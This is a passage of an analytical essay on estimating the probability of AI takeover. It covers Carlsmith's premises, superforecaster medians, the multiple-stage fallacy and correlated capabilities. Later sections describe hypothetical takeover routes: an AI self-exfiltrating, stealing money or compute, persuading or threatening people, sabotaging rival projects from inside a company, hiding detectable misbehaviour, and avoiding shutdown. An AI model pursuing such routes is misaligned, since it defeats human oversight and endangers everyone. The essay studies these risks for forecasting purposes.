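When Carlsmith put low and high values into all six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. If the six premises were equally likely, probabilities of about 46% each would give 1% and about 86% each would give 40%, so a person could arrive at either result without seeming extreme on any one question. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, filled in the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, then decided he had been too low on high-impact failures and moved to about 4%. He thought the difference between his answer and Carlsmith's was tiny compared with the uncertainty in both.

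Carlsmith's May 2022 note raised the estimate to above 10% but gave no new values for the premises. If he had become certain of both timelines and incentives and kept his other four values, the product would have risen to only 9.9%. So he must have become more worried about a later premise, or have given more weight to catastrophes outside the six premises.

His most recent figure is vaguer. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. He gave no deadline and didn't break the estimate into steps. This confirms that he remains far more worried than he was in 2021, but "double-digit" could mean 10% or 90%, and an estimate without a deadline should be higher than one that stops at 2070.

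### The superforecasters' answers

In 2022 and 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in scored tournaments, to assess Carlsmith's premises. It also asked them when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how likely AGI was to cause an existential catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith then worked, recommended a $231,000 contract for this work.

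The superforecasters first read the report and answered alone, and many wrote reviews explaining their numbers. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers. Other superforecasters could also join in. In May 2023, Good Judgment reopened the questions for one last update. The published figures are the medians of everyone's final forecasts.

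| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the values above | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their medians for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. They were less pessimistic than he was about what happens after deployment, especially about disempowerment, which they put at 5% and he put at 40%.

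Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagree on the catastrophe premise, but he considers it largely a question of philosophy and ethics, on which a good forecasting record matters less. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians only to 0.5%. He has moved only a little towards their overall view, because their written arguments did not persuade him much and he is unsure how far to defer to them on long-range questions, where their record is less proven.

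In answer to the additional questions, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The 6% assumes that AGI arrives and extends the deadline by 130 years, so the difference between it and the 1% does not measure the effect of dividing the question into steps.

At such low probabilities, small differences in how a forecast is recorded can matter a lot. One forecaster originally entered 0.01% on several questions, but these entries did not match the accompanying review. After consulting Good Judgment, Carlsmith changed them in the public spreadsheet to vaguer answers, such as "less than 0.5%", an upper limit fifty times the original figure.

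### Why the fivefold gap does not prove bias

The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that all six premises are true when they considered them together, but their medians for the separate premises multiply to about 0.2%. Both figures are for the same event, so catastrophes outside the premises cannot explain the difference. The gap may not mean that multiplying the steps made the superforecasters' estimate five times too low.

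But the 0.2% may not be any one person's estimate. It comes from multiplying the median answers to the six questions, and those medians may come from six different people. Suppose three forecasters each assess the same two steps and multiply their own two probabilities correctly.

| Forecaster | Step one | Step two, given step one | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
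| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

The product of the medians is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The median of the products is 0.36, more than twice as high, even though nobody has made a mistake and each person's direct estimate would equal the product of their own step estimates. A and B each expect one step to be a serious obstacle but disagree about which, so taking the median at each step produces a combined forecast that includes both obstacles.

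The discrepancy went the other way among the philosophers and AI researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report before the superforecaster project. Nine of them gave a probability for every premise. Their median answers were 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 9.6%, but the median of their nine individual products is 3.5%. Anyone who applied the reasoning from the superforecasters to this group would conclude that multiplying steps had made the risk look almost three times too high.

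None of this shows that the superforecasters were free of bias. Testing for bias requires comparing each person's product with the same person's direct estimate. In its survey, Good Judgment explained the worry that an argument with many premises pushes estimates down, then asked each forecaster whether the product differed significantly from a direct estimate and, if so, in which direction. This is a much better test than comparing medians, but the forecasters had already worked through the premises and had just read why their answers might not match, and either could have influenced the direct estimate.

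The nine reviewers' figures illustrate the first problem. For eight of them, the overall probability equals the product of their six answers, apart from rounding. Most of them probably calculated the overall figure by multiplying, so the match is weak evidence that their judgments were consistent. The exception was the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, whose answers multiply to 44% but who put the overall risk at 65%. He worried about the "multiple-stage fallacy", Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for reaching a misleadingly low probability by multiplying the probabilities of many stages. Another reviewer, Nate Soares, rejected much of the six-step structure and put the risk above 77%.

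The gap between the reviewers is much larger than the one the superforecaster medians produced. Thorstad gave alignment difficulty 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%, and his total was about 0.00002%. Kokotajlo's 65% is roughly three million times higher. Both thought it fairly likely that APS systems would become feasible by 2070 (75% and 77%), so almost all of the difference comes from what they expected to happen afterwards.

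### Bates's simulation and the choice of average

Bates argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that the usual estimates are too high. Bates entered the essay in a contest in which the Future Fund, a charitable fund, offered prizes for changing its mind about AI risk. The essay draws on a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in the subject, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

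The survey adapts Carlsmith's premises by assuming that AGI already exists, setting no deadline, and adding a step in which nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic. The average answers to its six steps multiply to 18.7%, while respondents' direct estimates of the whole risk averaged 23.2%. The corresponding figures for self-described experts were 29.6% and 39.1%.

In both groups the multiplied figure is lower, by about a fifth in the first and a quarter in the second. Bates considered the two methods roughly consistent. Someone worried about multi-step estimates might see the predicted bias, but the multiplied figures are again products of averages, which can create a gap on their own. Suppose one respondent answers 80% to each of two questions and another answers 20% to each. Their own products are 64% and 4%, which average 34%. Their average answer to each question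 is 50%, and multiplying those averages gives only 25%. If respondents who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about the others, this effect could account for some or all of the gap in the survey.

Bates's main calculation uses randomly chosen individual answers rather than the average answers. A computer picks one respondent's answer to each question, multiplies the six picks, and repeats this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used the same method in 2018 to study why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of all the results, found by multiplying the 5,000 numbers together and taking the 5,000th root.

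Low results dominate because a high probability at one step cannot make up for a low one at another. Four steps at 60% each multiply to about 13%. A fifth step at 10% lowers the product to about 1.3%, and a sixth at 100% leaves it there. Bates thinks people miss this because they expect high and low guesses to cancel out, as good and bad days at work might.

This correctly explains why the simulated risks bunch near zero, but it does not make 1.6% the probability of catastrophe. If the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 0.5%, then about 500 of 1,000 such cases would have the higher risk and produce about 250 catastrophes, while the other 500 would produce two or three. The probability of catastrophe is therefore about 25%, the ordinary average of the two risks. Their geometric mean is 5%, far below the rate at which catastrophes would happen.

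The ordinary average in Bates's simulation is also much higher than the headline 1.6%, at "perhaps around 15%". With independent random picks, it should be close to 18.7%, the product of the survey's average answers. Most of the drop to 1.6% therefore comes from changing the kind of average, so the simulation does not reveal a lower risk that simpler methods had missed.

An expected risk of catastrophe, averaged over all the ways the world might be, is the probability of catastrophe. The comparison with alien civilisations obscures this, because an expected number of civilisations is not the probability that there are any. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy contained ten billion civilisations or none, the expected number would be five billion, but there would be an even chance that there would be none.

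Geometric means are legitimate for combining different forecasters' estimates, where an ordinary average gives great weight to the largest number. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, dropped its members' highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. The group had 11 forecasters, most of whom had at least read Carlsmith's report. Their combined estimate was a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. They estimated this directly and did not publish, for comparison, a figure calculated by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps.

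If Bates's 1.6% is a pooled opinion of this sort, it is an unusual one, because most of the 5,000 opinions are combinations of answers that no respondent gave. A simulated forecaster might combine one respondent's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containing a rogue AI. The 1.6% also depends heavily on very small answers. Changing one of 42 answers to a question from 1% to 0.01% would lower the geometric mean by about a tenth but barely change the ordinary average. Bates changed answers of 0% to 1%, reasoning that nobody could really have meant complete certainty.

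Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". If AGI came from simulating human brains, for instance, it might arrive at a different time and be easier to align, so the random pick for one question should affect the pick for the other. This problem matters less for the 1.6% than one might think. For the earlier pair of respondents, one who answered 80% twice and one who answered 20% twice, random mixing gives four equally likely products, 64%, 16%, 16% and 4%. Mixing lowers the ordinary average from 34% to 25%, but the geometric mean stays at 16%. It also moves results towards the middle, since half the products are now 16%, while the two real people's products are 64% and 4%.

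The same holds for any number of questions. As long as the pool of answers to each question stays the same, the geometric mean of the products does not depend on whose answers go together. Bates's own checks are consistent with this. Merging some of the related steps, so that each simulated risk needed fewer independent picks, made extremely low risks rarer but barely changed the geometric mean. The independence assumption does affect the ordinary average and the claim that the world probably has a risk below 3%. If individual respondents were consistently optimistic or consistently pessimistic across questions, their own products would be more spread out than the simulated ones, with more very low and very high risks.

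Bates argues from this spread that funders should plan separately for a low-risk and a high-risk world, and spend more on finding out which one they are in, because a policy designed for a medium risk may suit neither. Among the premises that involve AI acting out of human control, the most informative was whether a misbehaving AI could grow powerful enough to disempower humanity. The experts gave this 76% on average and the whole group 57%, and this disagreement accounted for almost all of the difference between their overall estimates. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differed most on this premise.

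## Why the steps are not independent

The forecaster who gave four capabilities a 50% chance each got 6.25% by assuming that they are independent. This assumption is implausible because all four may depend on how intelligent the AI is. If they do, an AI will tend to have most or few of them, and the chance that it has all four will be higher than 6.25%, even though each one is still 50% likely.

### One cause behind four capabilities

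Suppose the AI is equally likely to be generally strong or generally weak. A strong AI has each of the four capabilities with probability 0.9, and a weak one has each with probability 0.1. For an AI of either kind, the capabilities are independent. Each is still as likely as not overall, because half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1 is 0.5. But the probability of all four is now

0.5 × 0.9<sup>4</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> = 0.3281, or 32.8%.

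This is more than five times the original estimate. The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster uses the correct conditional probabilities, which rise from step to step. The last two columns show how many of 1,600 equally likely futures are left after each step.

| Capability | Probability, given the earlier ones | Futures left, common cause | Futures left, independence |
|---|---|---|---|
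| Acquiring resources | 0.50 | 800 | 800 |
| Persuasion | 0.82 | 656 | 400 |
| Self-exfiltration | 0.89 | 584 | 200 |
| Coordination | 0.90 | 525 | 100 |

The probabilities climb because each capability is evidence that the AI is strong. Once it has acquired resources, the chance that it is strong rises from 50% to 90%, so the chance that it can also persuade people is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Once it has both capabilities, it is almost 99% likely to be strong, so the probability of each remaining step is close to 0.9, the value for a strong AI.

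The AI has two of the four capabilities on average in both versions of the example, but the common cause makes extreme outcomes more likely. The chance that it has none of the four also rises from 6.25% to 32.8%. If the cause were so powerful that an AI always had all four or none, the joint probability would be 50%. That is the maximum, because four things cannot be more likely to happen together than any one of them is to happen. The joint probability could also be zero, if having three of the capabilities always ruled out the fourth. So if a forecaster says only that each capability is 50% likely, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

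### Imagining a success and seeing one

In principle, Carlsmith's conditional premises avoid the forecaster's mistake. But Yudkowsky argued in 2016 that using conditional probabilities is not enough, in a post prompted by Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump would not win the Republican nomination. Even people who know they should use conditional probabilities change their minds too little when they only imagine that the earlier stages succeeded, and would change them much more if they actually saw those successes. He tentatively suggests that people don't realise how much their picture of the world would have to change if something had already surprised them that badly.

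In the example above, a forecaster who only partly adjusted for the earlier steps succeeding might give probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. Their product is about 16%, less than half the correct figure, even though the rising probabilities make it look as if she accounted for the dependence.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that doctors will one day revive people who were frozen at death. Kaufman replied that all the probabilities were already conditional, and asked for more examples of people using the method, well or badly, before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter then pointed out that labelling the probabilities "conditional" does not ensure that they take into account why the earlier steps succeeded. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen successfully and stay frozen. If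 that happened, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. In that case someone would also be more likely to develop revival technology, and the commenter thought that nine of the ten remaining things that could go wrong would become less likely. To account for this, Kaufman would have had to think of such explanations for each of about 30 events and adjust every later probability to match.

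Soares made the same point about AI in his review of Carlsmith's report. He argued that if the world has got past one or two surprising stages, it probably contains some "underlying force" that makes the later stages likely too. For example, someone who doubts that AI will ever be good at long-term planning may also doubt that it could outwit a government. If AI then turns out to plan well, they should wonder whether they had underestimated it in general.

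Carlsmith was partly persuaded. He replied that he had been thinking about revising his disempowerment premise, because he might have underestimated the overlap between worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where it takes over.

### Success as evidence for a rival's view

The force that Soares describes could be a fact about the world, such as how fast AI improves, or about whose view of the world is correct. Soares noted that if the future follows the first few stages that someone named in advance, the reasoning that led them to name those stages was probably at least partly right. This is the main explanation in a 2023 essay on the multiple-stage fallacy. People usually estimate the risk of takeover because someone else thinks it is high, so each stage that succeeds is evidence for that other person's view and against the estimator's own.

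The essay compares this to a trader who bets against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on successive days and loses each time. It would be foolish for the trader to bet against the market on Boeing the next day with the same confidence, even if the reasons for the first three bets were unrelated and the trader learned nothing about how to value Boeing. This kind of update is difficult because the trader has to defer to a process without knowing why it has been right.

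How much to defer depends on how much the two views differed about the step that succeeded. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a pessimist's whole view is correct. The pessimist is 95% sure that alignment will be much harder than misalignment, while under this person's own view the probability is 40%. If alignment turns out to be that hard, the chance that the pessimist is right rises from 20% to about 37%. But if the step had been equally likely under both views, its success would have been no evidence for either. Carlsmith's timelines premise is close to the second case, since Thorstad and Kokotajlo roughly agreed on it despite disagreeing enormously overall. The argument therefore applies most strongly to the middle of Carlsmith's chain, where the reviewers disagreed most.

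The essay also sketches a proof about logical inductors, idealised reasoners from mathematical logic. If a simple process produces an endless list of consistent statements, a logical inductor that assumes the earlier ones are true will eventually assign the next one a probability near 1. This makes it look rational to defer to a successful rival, but the result describes what happens in the limit, so it may not apply to Carlsmith's list of six items.

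The essay's author used the probabilities given by Carlsmith's reviewers to look for evidence that people's answers to different premises share a source. The author converted each probability into log-odds, which spread out values near 0% and 100%, and calculated how the answers to each pair of premises correlated across reviewers. More of the correlations were positive than chance would predict if each were equally likely to be positive or negative, so a reviewer who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to others.

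The author rightly warned readers to put almost no trust in this result. There were only about ten reviewers, and the author left one out and had to fill in some answers for Soares, who had divided the argument differently. Each reviewer's answer to one premise also enters into several of the correlations, so they are not independent of one another, which undermines the significance test.

Even a much larger sample would not show whether reviewers made the alleged mistake, because the correlations compare different people and the mistake happens within one person's reasoning. A consistent pessimist and a consistent optimist would together produce positive correlations between answers even if both had conditioned perfectly. The pattern does suggest that general attitudes, such as a belief that institutions usually cope, influence several answers at once. Someone with that belief should hold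 it less firmly after assuming that institutions have already failed twice, but the correlations do not show whether the reviewers did so.

### Making the shared cause a premise

Carlsmith's main reply to Soares was that some arguments do have many independent parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. He adds that if you did win the lottery, you should wonder about the person who made the prediction. A good formulation divides an argument where it naturally divides, and if one factor makes several premises likely together, it makes that factor a separate premise.

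In the example of the four capabilities, the forecaster first estimates a 50% chance that the AI is generally strong. Assuming that it is, she then gives each of the four capabilities a 90% chance, so the product is 32.8%. She doesn't have to imagine a series of surprises and guess how much to update, because the shared cause is already on the list.

Ignoring weak AIs barely changes the estimate from this chain, because they have all four capabilities in only one in 10,000 cases. In general, though, the branch where the shared factor is absent matters. Carlsmith accepts that the risk there may be substantial, so the forecaster has to estimate the risk from each branch and add the two, which a single chain of premises does not do.

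Carlsmith's six premises leave out most of the factors that he thinks might play this role. When Soares raised the point, Carlsmith suggested three: a fast take-off in AI capabilities that leaves one AI or group far ahead of everyone else, general incompetence on the part of civilisation, and the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general." The third is partly a joke, but it points to a different kind of correlation. The difficulty of alignment seems to have little causal connection with when advanced AI arrives or how well governments respond, but a forecaster may still see them as correlated because one school of thought makes confident predictions about all three. Carlsmith also insists that "AI will arrive", "alignment is hard" and "we will fail" are separate claims, and that a reasonable person's doubts about one may have little to do with their doubts about the others.

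His reply is correct advice for building an estimate, but it works only for shared causes that the forecaster has thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about the shared causes that people do not think of until they have been surprised.

### Whether AI capabilities rise together

The most obvious candidate for a common cause is general capability. Researchers can look for it by collecting the scores of many existing AI models on many benchmarks (standard tests of abilities such as mathematics or programming) and finding the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If this one combination accounts for nearly all the variation, a model that is good at one of these abilities is usually good at the others. Psychologists have long used similar methods to study human intelligence, and call the common factor *g*.

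Early studies differed on how many factors underlie language models' scores. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues summarised benchmark scores with a few components, the first of which was the most important.

More recent analyses mostly point to one dominant factor. Epoch AI combined 39 benchmarks into a single index and reports in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that a model's index predicted its individual scores well. Epoch nicknamed the clearest remaining pattern "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch measured how similarly each pair ranked the models, on a scale where 1 means identically and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests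 of mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor explained 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. In humans, researchers typically attribute 40–60% of the variation to *g*.

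Some of this agreement may arise from comparing models released years apart. Epoch AI warns that such comparisons inflate the correlations, because a new model beats an old one at almost everything. Knowing that next year's models will beat a model from 2022 at both hacking and lying does little to help a forecaster predict whether the best at hacking will also be the best at lying. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) partly answers this objection, since it analysed a snapshot of frontier models from August 2026 and still found that the first component explained 79.4% of the variation.

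Alternatively, the factor may mostly reflect the size of the models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) raises this suspicion about the first component in the 2024 work. This would be a flaw for anyone who wants to measure ability separately from size. It matters less for the question of takeover, because size would then be a common cause like the one in the example. If developers build larger models, several abilities will improve at once.

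The choice of tests is a more serious limitation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* itself takes the single factor as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Adding different tests can change the result. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on a programming benchmark were almost unrelated to scores on a test of difficult general knowledge (correlation 0.04). The knowledge test was not, however, among the five benchmarks behind the 90% figure. None of these main results comes from watching models deceive their overseers or copy themselves to other computers. Persuading a suspicious official might depend on general capability as much as mathematics does, or it might depend more on what developers train a model to do.

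Even with a common factor, a model can reach different thresholds at different times. Suppose AI agents succeed at 80% of one kind of task but only 25% of another. Both rates could rise together for years while the second stays far below the first.

The four capabilities are probably correlated enough that multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low a figure for the chance that an AI will have all of them by a given date. If they depended only on general capability, an AI would acquire them in order of difficulty, and that chance would equal the probability of having the hardest one. The evidence supports a weaker link than that, so a forecaster still has to consider which capability will come last. The benchmarks provide no evidence about the steps that are not capabilities, such as a company's decision to deploy a system or a government's decision to ban it.

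### When early failures make later steps harder

Dependence between steps can lower the joint probability as well as raise it. In Carlsmith's chain, an early step can make a later one less likely through corrective feedback, in which people respond to early harm with recalls, laws or bans.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI causes a visible disaster that stops short of takeover. If it does, governments respond, and the chance of a later takeover is 10%. If it does not, nobody is alarmed, and the chance is 30%. The overall chance of takeover is then 20%, and three-quarters of that risk comes from futures without a warning disaster. A forecaster who treated the two events as independent would give a 10% chance to a disaster followed by a takeover, when the correct figure is 5%.

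Carlsmith's fourth premise requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, which could come from either a contained disaster or a takeover that succeeded at the first attempt. The 40% he gives to disempowerment is therefore an average over worlds where the damage is a warning and worlds where the takeover has already succeeded. Soares thinks there are few worlds of the first kind, because an AI able to do that much damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone. If AI improves quickly, it might go from the first ability to the second in a very short time.

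He also doubts that people would make good use of a warning. COVID-19 cost on the order of $10 trillion, and he predicted that it would not even lead to a worldwide end to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. Carlsmith thinks the response would depend on how frightening the event was. If a rogue AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, and people stopped it only by shutting down the internet, he would expect research bans and even threats to bomb the data centres of countries that carried on.

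Some people are already concerned at a much lower level of damage. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" because of the risk of losing control. This makes it harder to argue that nobody will react until it is too late. But the signatories were only asking for restrictions, and the feedback Carlsmith describes requires someone to impose restrictions that work.

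Corrective feedback also becomes weaker as AI systems become more capable. Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for attempts to seek power by systems weak enough for people to catch. A more capable system is better at predicting which attempts people would detect, so it makes fewer of them. Developers who penalise a model for lying may teach it only to avoid lies they can detect. People might then see fewer incidents and conclude that they had solved the problem. Greater general capability would therefore reduce the warnings while making the later steps easier for the AI, so the protection Carlsmith describes is least reliable when the AI is most likely to succeed at those steps.

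### The dispute over a 2.6% estimate

A recent argument about a five-step estimate depends on these questions. The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. He listed five things that might prevent this, and considered each one assuming the earlier ones had not.

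| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% | 30% |
| People see near-misses and shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

The probabilities in the last column multiply to 2.6%, which Adelstein considers horrifyingly high. Only the fifth step is about the AI's ability to win a conflict. He originally gave the AI a 70% chance of having that ability, and raised it to 80% after learning that models could probably run on a personal computer. This raised the total from 2.3% to 2.6%.

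Adelstein knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but said he wasn't committing it because he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages." He argued that Trump's early victories made his later ones very likely, but that a failure of ordinary training would not make the failure of every other safeguard nearly certain.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that saying this is not the same as doing it. He focused on the second and third steps. Adelstein expects sophisticated methods to work partly because reinforcement learning can direct an AI's drives and the AI can be trained in many different environments. But these are largely the same techniques used in ordinary training, which the third step assumes has already failed. Harms concluded that Adelstein had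 counted the same evidence twice.

The objection is a good one, and a simple model shows how much it could matter. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that alignment is easy, in which case ordinary training and sophisticated methods each have a 95% chance of working. If alignment is hard, their chances are 20% and 30% respectively. Overall, ordinary training then works 70% of the time, as in Adelstein's estimate, and sophisticated methods work about 73% of the time. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that sophisticated methods work drops to about 37%. Using 37% in the third step and changing nothing else raises Adelstein's risk estimate from 2.6% to 5.4%.

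These numbers are invented, and Adelstein could answer that his 70% already allows for the bad news. Some of his reasons would still hold if ordinary training failed. For example, he expects AI systems to help with alignment research, and he thinks researchers might build a lie detector by studying models they had trained to lie. Harms doubts that people could trust research from an AI they had failed to align. Merging the two steps, as Harms suggests, would not change the total by itself, because two successive 70% chances amount to a 91% chance that at least one works. But Adelstein would then have to ask whether he is 91% sure that somebody will solve alignment in time.

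Harms also applied Adelstein's method to the fourth step. For a near-miss to save humanity, the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these has an 80% chance, multiplying them gives about a one-in-three chance of all five, well below Adelstein's 60%. The safe outcome can also depend on a long list of conditions, then, but this estimate is open to the same criticism as the original, because its five steps are not independent either. A disaster bad enough to unite people would also make them more willing to support a lasting ban.

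Conditioning on earlier steps can sometimes lower the estimated risk. If every attempt at alignment has failed, AI systems are more likely to misbehave in public before they are able to take over. Adelstein relies on this when he says that an AI would pass through stages where it had dangerous desires but lacked the power to act on them successfully. Harms agrees that there will be such a period but disputes that it will frighten enough people. Governments might respond to a disaster by taking over AI development and racing each other.

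Adelstein accepted Harms's restatement of the five steps as accurate. He also conceded to Harms that current models had seemed safe more because they were not very agentic than because they were nice, which weakens his evidence for the second step. The host of the podcast Doom Debates again accused him of a multiple-stage fallacy in *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), but later admitted, in a comment on Harms's critique, that he had not identified what was wrong with the steps during the debate. Harms would replace all five steps with the questions of whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether it will be fine if they do. That removes the risk of updating too little between the middle steps, but anyone who answers the second question directly still has to judge how likely alignment is to succeed and what people will do if it fails.

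## When one capability can replace another

The forecaster who arrived at 6.25% assumed that the four capabilities are independent, that an AI system needs all of them to take over, and that it has only one way to get each. But "acquiring resources" covers several different activities, and an AI that fails at one might succeed at another. It might also be able to take over with only three of the four capabilities. Either possibility makes takeover more likely than her estimate implies, even if the steps are independent.

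### Other ways to perform a step, and ways around it

In one kind of substitution, the step is still required, but the AI can perform it in more than one way. Carlsmith's 2021 report contains many examples. To get money, an AI could steal it, invest, sell goods and services, or gain influence over someone rich. To get computing power, it could hack into other people's machines, or rent, buy or manufacture its own. To get people to work for it, it could pay them, promise them things, persuade them or threaten them. An AI that can't steal money by breaking into a bank may still be able to earn it by selling software.

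Carlsmith listed these routes partly to show how many obstacles an AI would face. An AI that hacks has to beat the defences in place at the time, a large secret factory is hard to hide, and a chip plant costs billions of dollars. He calls going from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial". His list is therefore evidence that alternatives exist, but not that any of them would work.

The other kind of substitution removes the step from the pathway. If factories and weapons are automated, an AI that controls them may not need human workers, so its ability to pay, persuade or threaten them would no longer matter. Kaj Sotala looks for such pathways in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2018 book chapter. A risk is disjunctive if any one of several pathways could lead to disaster, so that blocking one of them is not enough to prevent it.

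Sotala was responding to a familiar story in which researchers build an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes, and takes over the world. Critics said that this story has too many details to be likely. In a summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala agrees with them about the single story but offers alternatives to each part of it. An AI might not need superintelligence if it had the few capabilities that matter for takeover. It might not need to escape if people released it, or if it stayed officially confined but made all the important decisions. In one scenario, an AI strategy adviser never leaves Google. The company follows its recommendations, grows too powerful for society to restrain, and becomes the dominant power in the world, while the adviser's code quietly sabotages rival AI projects.

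The two kinds of substitution call for different defences. If an AI needs money to take over and has three ways to get it, people can stop it by blocking all three. That won't be enough if the AI can also take over without money.

### What could stand in for each capability

An AI needs resources, but it doesn't necessarily have to acquire them itself, because people may provide them. Developers already supply their models with computing power. Sotala imagines owners putting an AI in charge of a major corporation and letting it use everything the corporation has. Human supporters could also spend their own money on the AI's behalf. But even with help, the AI would still need computers and electricity, and money can't immediately buy chips that nobody has made yet.

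Another weakness of granted resources is that the people who granted them can take them back. An AI might run a company for years with the owners' permission, but it hasn't taken over the company unless it could keep control if they changed their minds. Legitimate access can therefore replace the ability to gain a strong position, but not the ability to keep it once people object.

Persuasion matters because people can help an AI or stop it. Payment or threats can sometimes replace persuasion, although anyone the AI approaches might report it. Some people might help without any inducement from the AI. Sotala suggests that criminals or terrorists might free an AI for their own purposes, others because they believe confining it is wrong, and someone close to death out of desperation. Competition could also lead ordinary companies to give AI more authority. If a firm's rivals profit from doing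 so, its managers have a reason to do the same, even if no AI has argued for it.

A good track record can also replace persuasion. Sotala describes an AI that only gives advice but has never been wrong, so no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it. In all these cases, though, an AI with no skill at persuasion still depends on the people who could stop it being unaware, unwilling or too late.

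Self-exfiltration puts an AI beyond its developer's control, but human decisions could do the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. Somebody could also steal or leak a model. Or the AI could gain power while staying where it is, as Google's adviser does in Sotala's scenario.

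In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares two well-known stories that differ on this point. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable copies itself out of the lab, then creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power. In the scenario *AI 2027*, each model helps to build and align the next, until a badly misaligned one ensures that its successor is even worse. All of this happens inside a company and the government institutions that rely on it. Barak finds the second story much more realistic because it depends less on a sudden jump in capability, but he thinks that this scenario has become less likely and that people should be able to see warning signs.

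Even a released AI needs hardware, and one that stays in the lab still has to avoid being switched off. An AI that people can shut down at any time has not taken over, so every pathway must include some protection against shutdown. Escape is one such protection, but control of the data centres would also work, and so might an economy so dependent on AI that nobody dares to turn it off.

Stix and colleagues recommend limiting an AI's permissions, which makes it harder for the access it is given to replace an ability it lacks. These limits do little about thieves or companies that ignore the advice.

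Coordination is unnecessary if a single system could take over alone. Carlsmith also thinks that many systems could cause a catastrophe without coordinating, if the effects of their misbehaviour added up. For example, thousands of systems might each take control of a little money or infrastructure, and people might be unable to recover it all. Humans could also do some of the coordinating, since armies and large companies already link their systems together. But if no single system could take over and people can deal with each in turn, the systems have to act together somehow.

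### Numbers in place of superior intelligence

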